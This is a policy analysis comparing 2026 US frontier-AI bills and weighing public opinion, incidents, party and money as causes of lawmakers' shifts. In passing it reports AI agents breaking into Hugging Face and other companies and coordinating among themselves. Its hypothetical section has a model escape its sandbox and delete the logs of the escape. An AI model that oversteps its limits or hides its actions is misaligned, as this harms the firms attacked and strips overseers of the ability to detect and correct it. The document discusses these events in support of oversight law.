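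Safety groups had been pushing Trahan in this direction. On September 16, a coalition organized by ARI (2026) wrote to Senate leaders with three minimum demands for a federal law: binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to add stricter rules. The signers included Public Knowledge, despite its support for the July bill, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The revised bill meets the demands on audits and state laws but sets no binding safety standards. The election probably mattered as well. Trahan released her summary 16 days after it, and Democrats had won enough House seats to pass a bill there without Obernolte.

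### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, two Democrats who had objected to preemption in Trahan's bill, published their own outline the same day with Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah. Their bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, was a discussion draft by early December. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills.

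Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test frontier models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when a model did something unintended that harmed an outsider.

The draft's most unusual clause concerns AI that helps to build its successors. CAISI could make a company set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on development inputs such as computing power, and could require a given level of human oversight. These powers would let CAISI forbid fully automated AI research. An earlier bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have required CAISI to track such research, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The new clause would give the government a way to slow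 a company down, which Hakeem Jeffries had asked for in September without naming a bill.

Maloy described the draft in much milder terms. She said companies should "show they've done their homework" and that the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). She did not mention that the federal government would be the outside reviewer. She stressed that Utah could keep its own safeguards. White House pressure on Doug Fiefia's transparency bill had given Utah Republicans like her a local reason to oppose preemption.

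Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require licensing for advanced models, as Sam Altman had proposed in 2023. Like Trahan's bill, it assigns the testing to independent organizations. Schiff had explained his reasons on September 13 in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), writing that Congress had failed to regulate social media and that researchers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents." He also favored independent monitors inside AI companies.

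The table compares the three bills. A dash means that Hashim and colleagues mention no such provision.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
| Coverage | Frontier models, with duties in the July version rising with the developer's size | The most advanced models | Frontier models, including those used only internally |
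| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a release | The government | The government, whose approval every release needs | The commerce secretary |
| Liability | – | – | Developers liable for unintended actions against outsiders |
| Limits on automated AI research | None directly | None directly | CAISI may cap growth in capabilities and require human oversight |
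| Start | Main rules due within 180 days in the July version | – | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, described on September 23 in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), goes further than all three. The shift toward stricter bills since June is therefore mostly among legislators who want AI development to continue. In the summer Trahan could call her bill the strongest ever introduced, but by December her revised version was the least demanding of the three.

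### One dangerous model under the three bills

Suppose a company has trained a model that can break into well-defended networks. In an internal test, the model gets out of its sandbox (the closed environment that should contain it) and deletes the logs of the escape. The managers believe they have fixed the problem and plan to use the model for AI research for three months, then sell it.

The FRONTIER Act would require the company to report the escape, within 72 hours if Trahan has kept the deadline from July. An outside organization would judge whether the company's safety plan was adequate. Federal officials could block the model if they thought it dangerous enough. But they would have no federal safety standard to cite, so they would have to build their own case for blocking it, perhaps in court.

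Schiff's bill would put the company in a weaker position, because the company could not sell the model until the government approved it. A cautious or overworked official could stop the release by doing nothing. But the license covers only release, so on its own it would not prevent the three months of internal research. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was also internal.

The SAFE AI Act directly addresses that period. Government evaluators would test the model before the company used it for research. If the model failed, the company could not decide on its own that it had fixed the problem. CAISI could also require people to supervise the research. If the model still broke into another firm's systems, that firm could hold the developer liable even if nobody at the developer had intended the break-in.

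These protections would apply only once the law was in force. If the president signed the SAFE AI Act on March 1, 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028. Until then, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders, but only for models the government knew about.

### Objections to the bills

Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness, calling it "a very, very long wait." Within two months, OpenAI's agents went from leaving notes for one another to breaking into Hugging Face. The usual reply is that the government has to write standards and hire evaluators before it can enforce anything, and that the emergency power would cover the worst cases in the meantime.

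A shorter deadline would not necessarily help. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong post, points out that the July bill gave a long list of duties to an under secretary whose office was created by a single line in the definitions. Much of the work was due within 180 days, a deadline that an office with no staff could easily miss. A better compromise would be to start incident reporting at once and leave the standards for later, since reporting needs little more than someone to receive the reports.

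The other two bills rely on private verifiers, which is a problem. Under the June draft, each developer would have hired its own auditor, giving the auditor a reason to keep its client happy. The pressure would be greater because auditors would have few other possible clients. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different proposal, counted roughly five frontier labs and suggested that government testing could be faster and more independent.

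Supporters of private verification answer that it adapts faster. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praised the July bill for not writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, an organization that supports independent verification, argued that licensed verifiers would compete to improve their methods and could lose their licenses for poor work. The July bill had rules on conflicts of interest and required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report each year on whether the verifiers remained independent. These precautions are sensible, but a regulator usually learns that a verifier did poor work after a model has caused trouble, which is too late if the trouble is a catastrophe.

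The Institute for Security and Technology warned that mandatory federal evaluations would constrain companies only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. If the SAFE AI Act passed without enough money for evaluators, companies would face either long queues or superficial tests.

Obernolte answered complaints about the burden on developers by saying that the July bill covered only companies with large research budgets and spared smaller ones "unnecessary federal red tape." That answer is convincing for audits, which cost a company like OpenAI very little compared with training a model, but less so for the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth in capabilities. Those limits would bind American companies and not Chinese ones, so the objection about China that Republicans raised against a pause applies to them too. Beyer and his partners could reply that CAISI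 would not have to impose the limits, and that a company whose model is helping to build the next one needs some outside limit.

### The argument for one federal rule

Preemption still had advocates after the sponsors dropped it. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, argued on December 2 that Congress, not the states, must control a technology so central to national security and foreign relations. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the July bill, had also preferred uniform standards to a "fifty-state" patchwork. Companies train one model and offer it everywhere, so a single strict state can in practice set the rule for the whole country.

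Jacobs replies that federal law should be "a floor – not a ceiling." The ARI coalition warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. A floor would cause companies little trouble under the laws passed so far. For example, New York's usual deadline for incident reports is shorter than California's, so a company that meets it generally meets both. But state and federal law would conflict if a state banned a model that the federal government had licensed.

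Preempting SB 53 in exchange for voluntary standards would have made the public less safe, but replacing it with the SAFE AI Act would sacrifice much less protection, because the federal rules would be far stricter than California's. Carson had already accepted a trade of this kind in principle. Democrats stopped offering preemption just as their bills became strong enough to justify it. They may be saving it as a later concession to Republicans, or they may no longer trust a future Congress to keep the federal rules strong.

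### What the new Congress changes

All of these bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control which bills get hearings and votes in both chambers. With at least 259 House seats, they could pass any of the three in the House without Republican votes. They will also be able to issue subpoenas, so Greg Casar's unanswered questions to OpenAI and Anthropic may get answers.

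Democrats disagree about which committees should handle AI legislation. Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. In November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their committees' jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. Trahan sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which would handle most frontier bills, but the IAPP's *A View from DC* noted in June that she had no leadership post there. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer beat Chris Van Hollen on December 1 to remain the Democrats' leader. Van Hollen had supported a joint committee of both chambers on AI, and Schumer has not said what he thinks of it.

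In the Senate, even a united Democratic caucus will need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Maloy supports the bill but can't vote on it there, since she is in the House. Hawley wants mandatory testing and might be open to parts of the SAFE AI Act. John Thune's unfinished bill with Amy Klobuchar could attract more Republicans, but Ted Cruz, who is helping to write it, still wants preemption. To reach 60, Democrats may have to offer some version of the override that Trahan removed.

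The president's veto is a bigger obstacle. If every member voted, overriding it would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Trump has also asked for preemption, which none of the three bills offers. Schiff could argue that his bill only writes into law what the administration did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. But the bill would require officials to review every company's models under published rules, and Trump has so far preferred to choose when to act.

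States may act before Congress does. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, as Lau and colleagues reported, and now hold 30 governorships. If several of those states pass laws like New York's, companies will have more reason to accept a strict federal bill in return for a single set of rules, and so will Republicans who dislike the state laws.

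## Public opinion, incidents, party and money: which explains the changes

Between June and December 2026, Lori Trahan stopped asking Congress to override state AI laws, Brett Guthrie endorsed a kill switch, and the White House went from calling the danger a hoax to agreeing on safety deadlines with AI companies. They may have been responding to voters, to the break-ins by AI agents, to party leaders or to donors. Each cause would have produced a different pattern in who changed position, when and by how much.

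### What voters wanted and what they cared about

If politicians were following voters, both parties should have moved at about the same time, because majorities of both parties' voters want more regulation, and they should have moved most on the subjects voters care about most. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) estimated opinion on 39 policies in every state and found that the law matched the majority's view only about half the time, though more often on issues that got more public attention. Whether voters want AI regulation, how much they care about it and whether they fear a catastrophe are therefore worth measuring separately.

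Support for regulation was high long before 2026. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey cited by Governing, 67% were concerned that government would not go far enough in regulating generative AI, and only 39% of Republicans thought it would go too far. The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, six weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The Star-Telegram reported that 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a formal government review of models before wide release.

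The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the best evidence of change, because 1,241 people answered the same questions twice, in February or March and again in June or July. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, which is within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centers in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%, more than the margin of error. The second round ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI's disclosure.

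General unease about AI has hardly changed in three years. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned, 52% were more concerned. The figure was also 52% in 2023, up from 38% in 2022, according to Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. Gallup, using different questions, found that attitudes improved for two years and then became less favorable in 2026. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them, although the size of the gap depended on whether people could choose a middle answer.

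Voters attach much less importance to AI than their support for regulation suggests. In May, 77% of registered voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but the question didn't ask them to weigh AI against other issues (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). A poll of 3,008 registered voters that began the day after Balara's article asked for their top two issues, and just 6% included AI (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

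AI did become more important to the public. Navigator, a progressive polling project, asks people to pick five priorities for the president and Congress. The share picking AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By comparison, 61% picked inflation and the cost of living.

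Fear of catastrophe is the hardest of the three to measure. In a September Politico poll, summarized in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a threat to human survival. But only 27% of the voters in Jain's poll thought extinction was likely, and nearly all of them left AI out of their top two issues. Because one poll measured whether people thought catastrophe was possible, another whether they were concerned about it, and the third whether they thought it was likely, the differences between their results don't show a trend.

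In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth," and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% when YouGov repeated the question that November, and MarketingProfs reported 36% for late 2024. YouGov found that concern rose again during 2025. By September 2026, liberals' and conservatives' levels of concern had diverged, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

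| Repeated question | Earlier | Later | On the right | On the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 52% (2023) | 52% (June 2026) | Republicans: 59% (2023), 50% (2025) | Democrats: 46% (2023), 51% (2025) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65% (early 2026) | 68% (summer 2026) | Republicans: 53%, then 58% | Democrats: 77%, then 80% |
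| Opposed to new data centers nearby (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 49% (early 2026) | 61% (summer 2026) | Republicans: 39%, then 54% | Democrats: 57%, then 69% |
| AI among top five priorities (Navigator Research) | 7% (December 2025) | 21% (October 2026) | – | – |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April 2023) | 36% (late 2024) | Conservatives: 45% (2023), 44% (September 2026) | Liberals: 42% (2023), 61% (September 2026) |

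These numbers fit the politics of data centers well. Opposition to them grew quickly in both parties, and politicians as different as Greg Abbott and Josh Shapiro became more skeptical. Voters' priorities also help explain what Congress attempted. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election, as of late September, was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs.

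They fit the frontier bills less well. Support for regulation was about as high in 2023, so it can't explain why Congress got serious in 2026. AI's growing importance to voters is a more plausible explanation, but most of the increase Navigator measured came between August and October, when Jacob Coxon, Dario Amodei, Hakeem Jeffries and Donald Trump were in the news talking about AI. Voters may have picked up the subject from them.

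Public opinion explains the changes on preemption least well. In early 2026 Annenberg asked who should take the lead on regulating AI, and 52% chose the federal government while 15% chose the states. Democrats favored federal leadership by a wider margin than Republicans did, yet it was Democrats in Congress who gave up on overriding state laws. A voter can want the federal government to lead and still accept stricter state rules, so Trahan did not defy public opinion by changing her bill. But there is no sign that public opinion caused her to change it.

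### Why the July break-ins moved few legislators before September

In political science, a focusing event is one that pushes a problem up the agenda. Thomas Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) defines such events as sudden, rare, and either harmful or a sign of worse harm to come. They also affect a particular place or community, and officials and the public hear about them at almost the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska meets all of these criteria. The tanker ran aground in March 1989, television showed the damage within days, and in August 1990 the president signed an oil spill law, after more than a decade of argument in Congress over the subject.

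The break-in at Hugging Face fits only partly. It was sudden and alarming, but it left no visible damage to film, and the known victims were technology companies that few voters had heard of. The news also came out in stages over seven weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic strongly influenced how the public first understood their own cases.

Events of this kind rarely change policy by themselves, as John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Somebody must also have a proposal ready, and the political conditions must be right. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, too soon to have started writing it in response. Most members had no bill ready and were about to leave for the August recess. Birkland also found that an event's effect depends on how well organized the interest groups around it are. Safety groups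 had staff, money and draft demands by July, so a lack of organization does not explain the slow start well.

Industry insiders spoke publicly in September. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic harmed nobody, so it wasn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense, but it provided someone who could explain on television what the break-ins meant. Within nine days of the resignation, far more House Democrats had called for canceling the recess than had signed the August letter to OpenAI. But the recess demand was easier to sign, and Congress was back in session with an election seven weeks away, so not all of the increase can be attributed to Coxon and Amodei.

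The public's view of the pace of AI barely changed. In February, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. In late September, after the break-ins and the resignations, the figure was 64% in another poll, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The two polls are not strictly comparable because Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose, but a large increase would probably still have shown up.

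Several of the year's biggest changes came too early for the break-ins to have caused them. By mid-June, Trump had signed his order on frontier models, the Commerce Department had cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI and Leading the Future's nonprofit had endorsed the Illinois bill. Trahan said she was motivated by how well Anthropic's Mythos model could hack, and Trump's order also used hacking ability as its test. Policymakers may therefore have been influenced as much by what new models could do when asked as by what models had done without permission. Counting demonstrations of such abilities as incidents would make incidents a much better explanation for the June changes, but that explanation would no longer involve accidents.

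The break-ins most visibly influenced the wording of proposals. In August, Suhas Subramanyam wanted new language on containment, and the SAFE AI Act would have the government test models before a company uses them internally. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited the rogue agents to press for a vote on a 2025 bill. These proposals had some precedent, since California's SB 53 already covered some dangers of internal use. It's also still early, since Congress took 17 months to respond to the Exxon Valdez oil spill and less than five months have passed since July.

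### Following the party, and opposing the president

Voters often take their policy views from politicians they already like. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) used surveys that interviewed the same people several times, and found that people were more likely to adopt their preferred candidate's position than to change candidates because of it. Trump often took both sides of an issue, so in an experiment for *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope could tell some people that he supported a conservative policy and others that he supported a liberal one. Many Republicans adopted the position they were told he held, whether it was conservative or liberal.

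Presidents also affect the other party. Frances Lee studied Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 in *Dividers, Not Uniters* (2008) and found that senators split more along party lines when the president had taken up an issue, even on non-ideological issues. On this theory, Republicans should have become less worried about AI once Trump returned to office and Democrats more worried, with the biggest change after his "hoax" posts of September 14.

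The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in February 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. The main change over that period was which party ran the government. Fox News found overall confidence largely unchanged since 2023, but a stable average can hide opposite shifts in the two parties.

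Worry about AI followed a similar path. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported that the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, while the share of Democrats rose by five. By late September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. Trump can't be the only reason Democrats became more worried, because their concern had already climbed from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president.

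Republican politicians had some freedom to disagree with Trump on AI because many of their voters had not adopted his position. *Trump and AI*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, found that 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure. Asked to choose a priority for AI, 73% of Republicans picked safety and 18% innovation. The interviews began the day after the "hoax" posts, so some respondents may not have heard about them yet.

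Trump's signals were also mixed. A senator who wanted to follow him could point to the voluntary program in June, the action against Anthropic, the "hoax" posts or, from September 29, the safety accord. He never forced a vote on any of it, so senators could disagree with him in remarks at the Capitol, which is much less politically risky than voting down his bill.

State Republicans had split from Trump earlier, mostly over preemption. According to Politico's *Poll* (2026), Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed Trump's effort to override state laws and tried unsuccessfully to pass an AI "bill of rights." Dean Ball, who led the drafting of the administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome." A Republican who breaks with the president may also persuade some voters. In *The Causal Effects of Elite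 Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (2017), David Broockman and Daniel Butler had state legislators send constituents letters about their positions. Many constituents came to agree, even when the letter gave little justification.

The dates only partly support the idea that Democrats moved because Trump took the other side. Jeffries called for slower development on September 13, the day before Trump wrote that the danger was a hoax, so he was not reacting to that claim. House Democrats had also already begun their letter about the recess. But Trump had complained in August that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry out of business, and his posts made him a much better target for Democrats than the recess schedule. Jeffries mentioned Trump when he made a more urgent appeal later on September 14.

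Democrats had some reason to think the issue would help them, though pollsters disagreed about how much. In an April Fox News poll, voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI by 51% to 46%, a lead within the margin of error. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* put them well ahead in September. Most of the apparent advantage disappears when respondents can say they trust neither party. Labow reported 23% for Democrats, 21% for Republicans and 39% for neither.

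Lieu worked with Moran on the issue, Josh Gottheimer with Mike Lawler, and Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs with Celeste Maloy, which suggests that Democrats did not mainly want a contrast with Trump. Partisanship better explains how far each party will go. Labow found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought development was too fast. In the Politico poll, Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of China. Congress shows a similar pattern, since Republicans have sponsored testing and a kill switch while the calls for a pause or a ban have come from the left. Americans as a whole want to slow AI development rather than stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, and that position is closer to Jeffries's than to Bernie Sanders's.

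### What money can buy

Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress for *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In three out of four cases, the contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to push votes against what the donors wanted. The studies that do find an effect are hard to interpret because donors give to people who already agree with them, as the AI networks did when they chose their House candidates in Texas.

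Donations do seem to help donors get meetings. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who had donated. The group told about a third of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials met the visitors three to four times as often when the request said they were donors. A meeting can lead to a changed definition or deadline in a bill that few people read, even if it doesn't change a vote.

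Trump signed a softer version of the June order on frontier models after David Sacks reportedly raised concerns about the draft, which looks like influence of that kind. But the heads of the largest AI companies can get a White House meeting whether or not they have donated to a super PAC, so this is better evidence of the industry's importance than of the effect of its donations.

Most research on political advertising finds small effects. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. On average, seeing an ad moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments, and its best estimate of the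 persuasive effect in general elections was zero.

Campaigns have more influence when voters can't rely on party labels, as in primaries and ballot measures. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw also found larger effects in lower-level races than in presidential ones. But the effects may not last. In a randomized test during Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, television ads moved voters noticeably, but the effect had mostly gone a week later (Alan Gerber and colleagues, *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011).

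So if AI money changed any result in 2026, it was most likely in a primary. Sledge found that most of the networks' primary money went to races whose outcome was in doubt, and the primary in New York's 12th district was close enough for a modest effect to matter. But both sides spent money there, and the side that spent more lost. The general election is a poor place to look for an effect, given the research and Gage's warning that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

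Bills in Congress grew stricter after Leading the Future announced more than $100 million in August 2025, but they should have grown weaker if donors had been steering Congress. The money for safety fits the direction of change somewhat better, and Brad Carson's Americans for Responsible Innovation ran ads in Massachusetts against the override in Trahan's first draft. But she kept part of the override for another five months and dropped it only after Democrats had won the House. Money did change Leading the Future itself, which softened its language and avoided most close races as its donors fell away.

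### Could a threat work without changing an election?

In theory, an interest group can influence a politician without spending money. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan describe how a group can threaten to fund a politician's opponent and never have to spend the money if the politician gives in. The contributions in public filings may therefore reflect only a small part of the group's influence. A super PAC that spends little may have little influence, or its threats may have worked.

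The poll numbers make deterrence more plausible. If 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, a legislator gains few votes by sponsoring a frontier safety bill. Even a low chance of facing $8 million in hostile ads and spending a year raising money to answer them could outweigh those votes and lead the legislator to choose another subject.

The order of events is also consistent with deterrence. The three strictest bills that would let AI development continue came out after the November 3 election, once Leading the Future had lost most of its close races. Adam Schiff, who introduced one of them, does not face voters again until 2030. But the Democrats' victory that day gave the party an equally good reason to stop compromising, and Beyer and Jacobs were already preparing their bill in October. Sanders and Greg Casar announced their proposed ban two months before the election.

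Counting the AI bills that members in safe and vulnerable seats sponsored before and after August 2025 would be a better test than looking at a few sponsors' behavior. If the threat worked, sponsorship by vulnerable members should have fallen relative to sponsorship by members in safe seats, particularly where the vulnerable member could expect a serious primary opponent. Interviews with the vulnerable members' staff could then help show whether the super PAC was the reason.

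### Nathaniel Moran and the kill switch

Moran, a Republican from East Texas, went further than most of his party when he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Lieu. Republican voters were unlikely to punish him for it, since 64% of them had just supported formal reviews of new models. But public opinion also gave him little reason to sponsor the bill, because his seat is safe and hardly anyone votes on AI.

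The break-in at Hugging Face explains why the bill received attention, and perhaps its exact date, but it explains little of its text. Moran would probably have sponsored a similar bill without the break-in.

Moran was not openly defying Trump on July 23. Trump had disavowed mandatory licensing in June, but the Commerce Department had also just forced Anthropic to switch off two models, and the "hoax" posts came almost eight weeks later. Party loyalty therefore did little to stop Moran, but it can't explain why he would join a California Democrat.

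Leading the Future's $200,000 for Moran had appeared by mid-October, after he sponsored the bill, which the network has never endorsed. If the money was meant to do more than improve the network's image, it was more likely meant to influence what Moran does next. If he reintroduces the bill in the new Congress with the same shutdown power and fines, the money will have had no visible effect. A milder version would raise the suspicion that the money influenced him, but he might also need one to win over more Republicans.

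All this helps explain Moran's decision, but it applies almost equally to dozens of other Republicans in safe seats who did not sponsor the bill. His own interest in the subject, or his working relationship with Lieu, probably explains why he did.

### How the explanations compare

| Explanation | What it explains best | What it explains badly |
|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | Both parties' turn against data centers | Why Congress acted on frontier AI in 2026 and not in 2023 |
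| Incidents | New clauses on containment and internal testing | The June order and OpenAI's support for state laws |
| Party | Why Democrats want to slow development and most Republicans don't | Republican dissent and bills with sponsors from both parties |
| Money | Leading the Future's softer tone, and perhaps some bills nobody wrote | Stricter bills after a $100 million pledge |

What the newest models could do and had done, together with warnings from the people who built them, best explains the timing of the frontier bills. Party better explains why members who agreed about the danger wanted different laws. Public opinion made regulation safe to support, but few voters demanded it. The evidence is weakest for money, but if money worked by deterring members, it would also leave the least evidence.

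Some of the most important changes had other causes, including objections from AI company employees. OpenAI switched to supporting the Illinois bill after its own employees expressed disappointment, before the break-ins and without any election at stake. AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, so these employees had a kind of influence over company policy that voters and members of Congress lacked. The employees also contributed to Greg Brockman's decision not to give Leading the Future a second $25 million.

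Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, when no AI agent had yet broken into another company's systems and his party had no common position on frontier models. The bill required much less of companies than the one he had vetoed, so he could accept it without changing his mind about how dangerous AI is. The same may be true of other politicians who opposed one bill and later supported another.

The White House's change of position in September is harder to explain. Trump called the danger a hoax on a Monday, and the next day Mike Johnson said that he and Trump would summon the companies' leaders. Public opinion does not change that fast, the president was not following his party, and the donors who opposed regulation had not asked for a safety accord. OpenAI's disclosure about federal websites came ten days after Johnson's remark. Dissent among Republicans may have had some effect, or Trump may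 have seen a chance to take charge of an issue that Democrats were starting to use against him.

The positions of John Thune and Hawley need less explanation, because both had been interested in AI law for years. By September 2026, reporters wanted their views, and both already had a bill to discuss.
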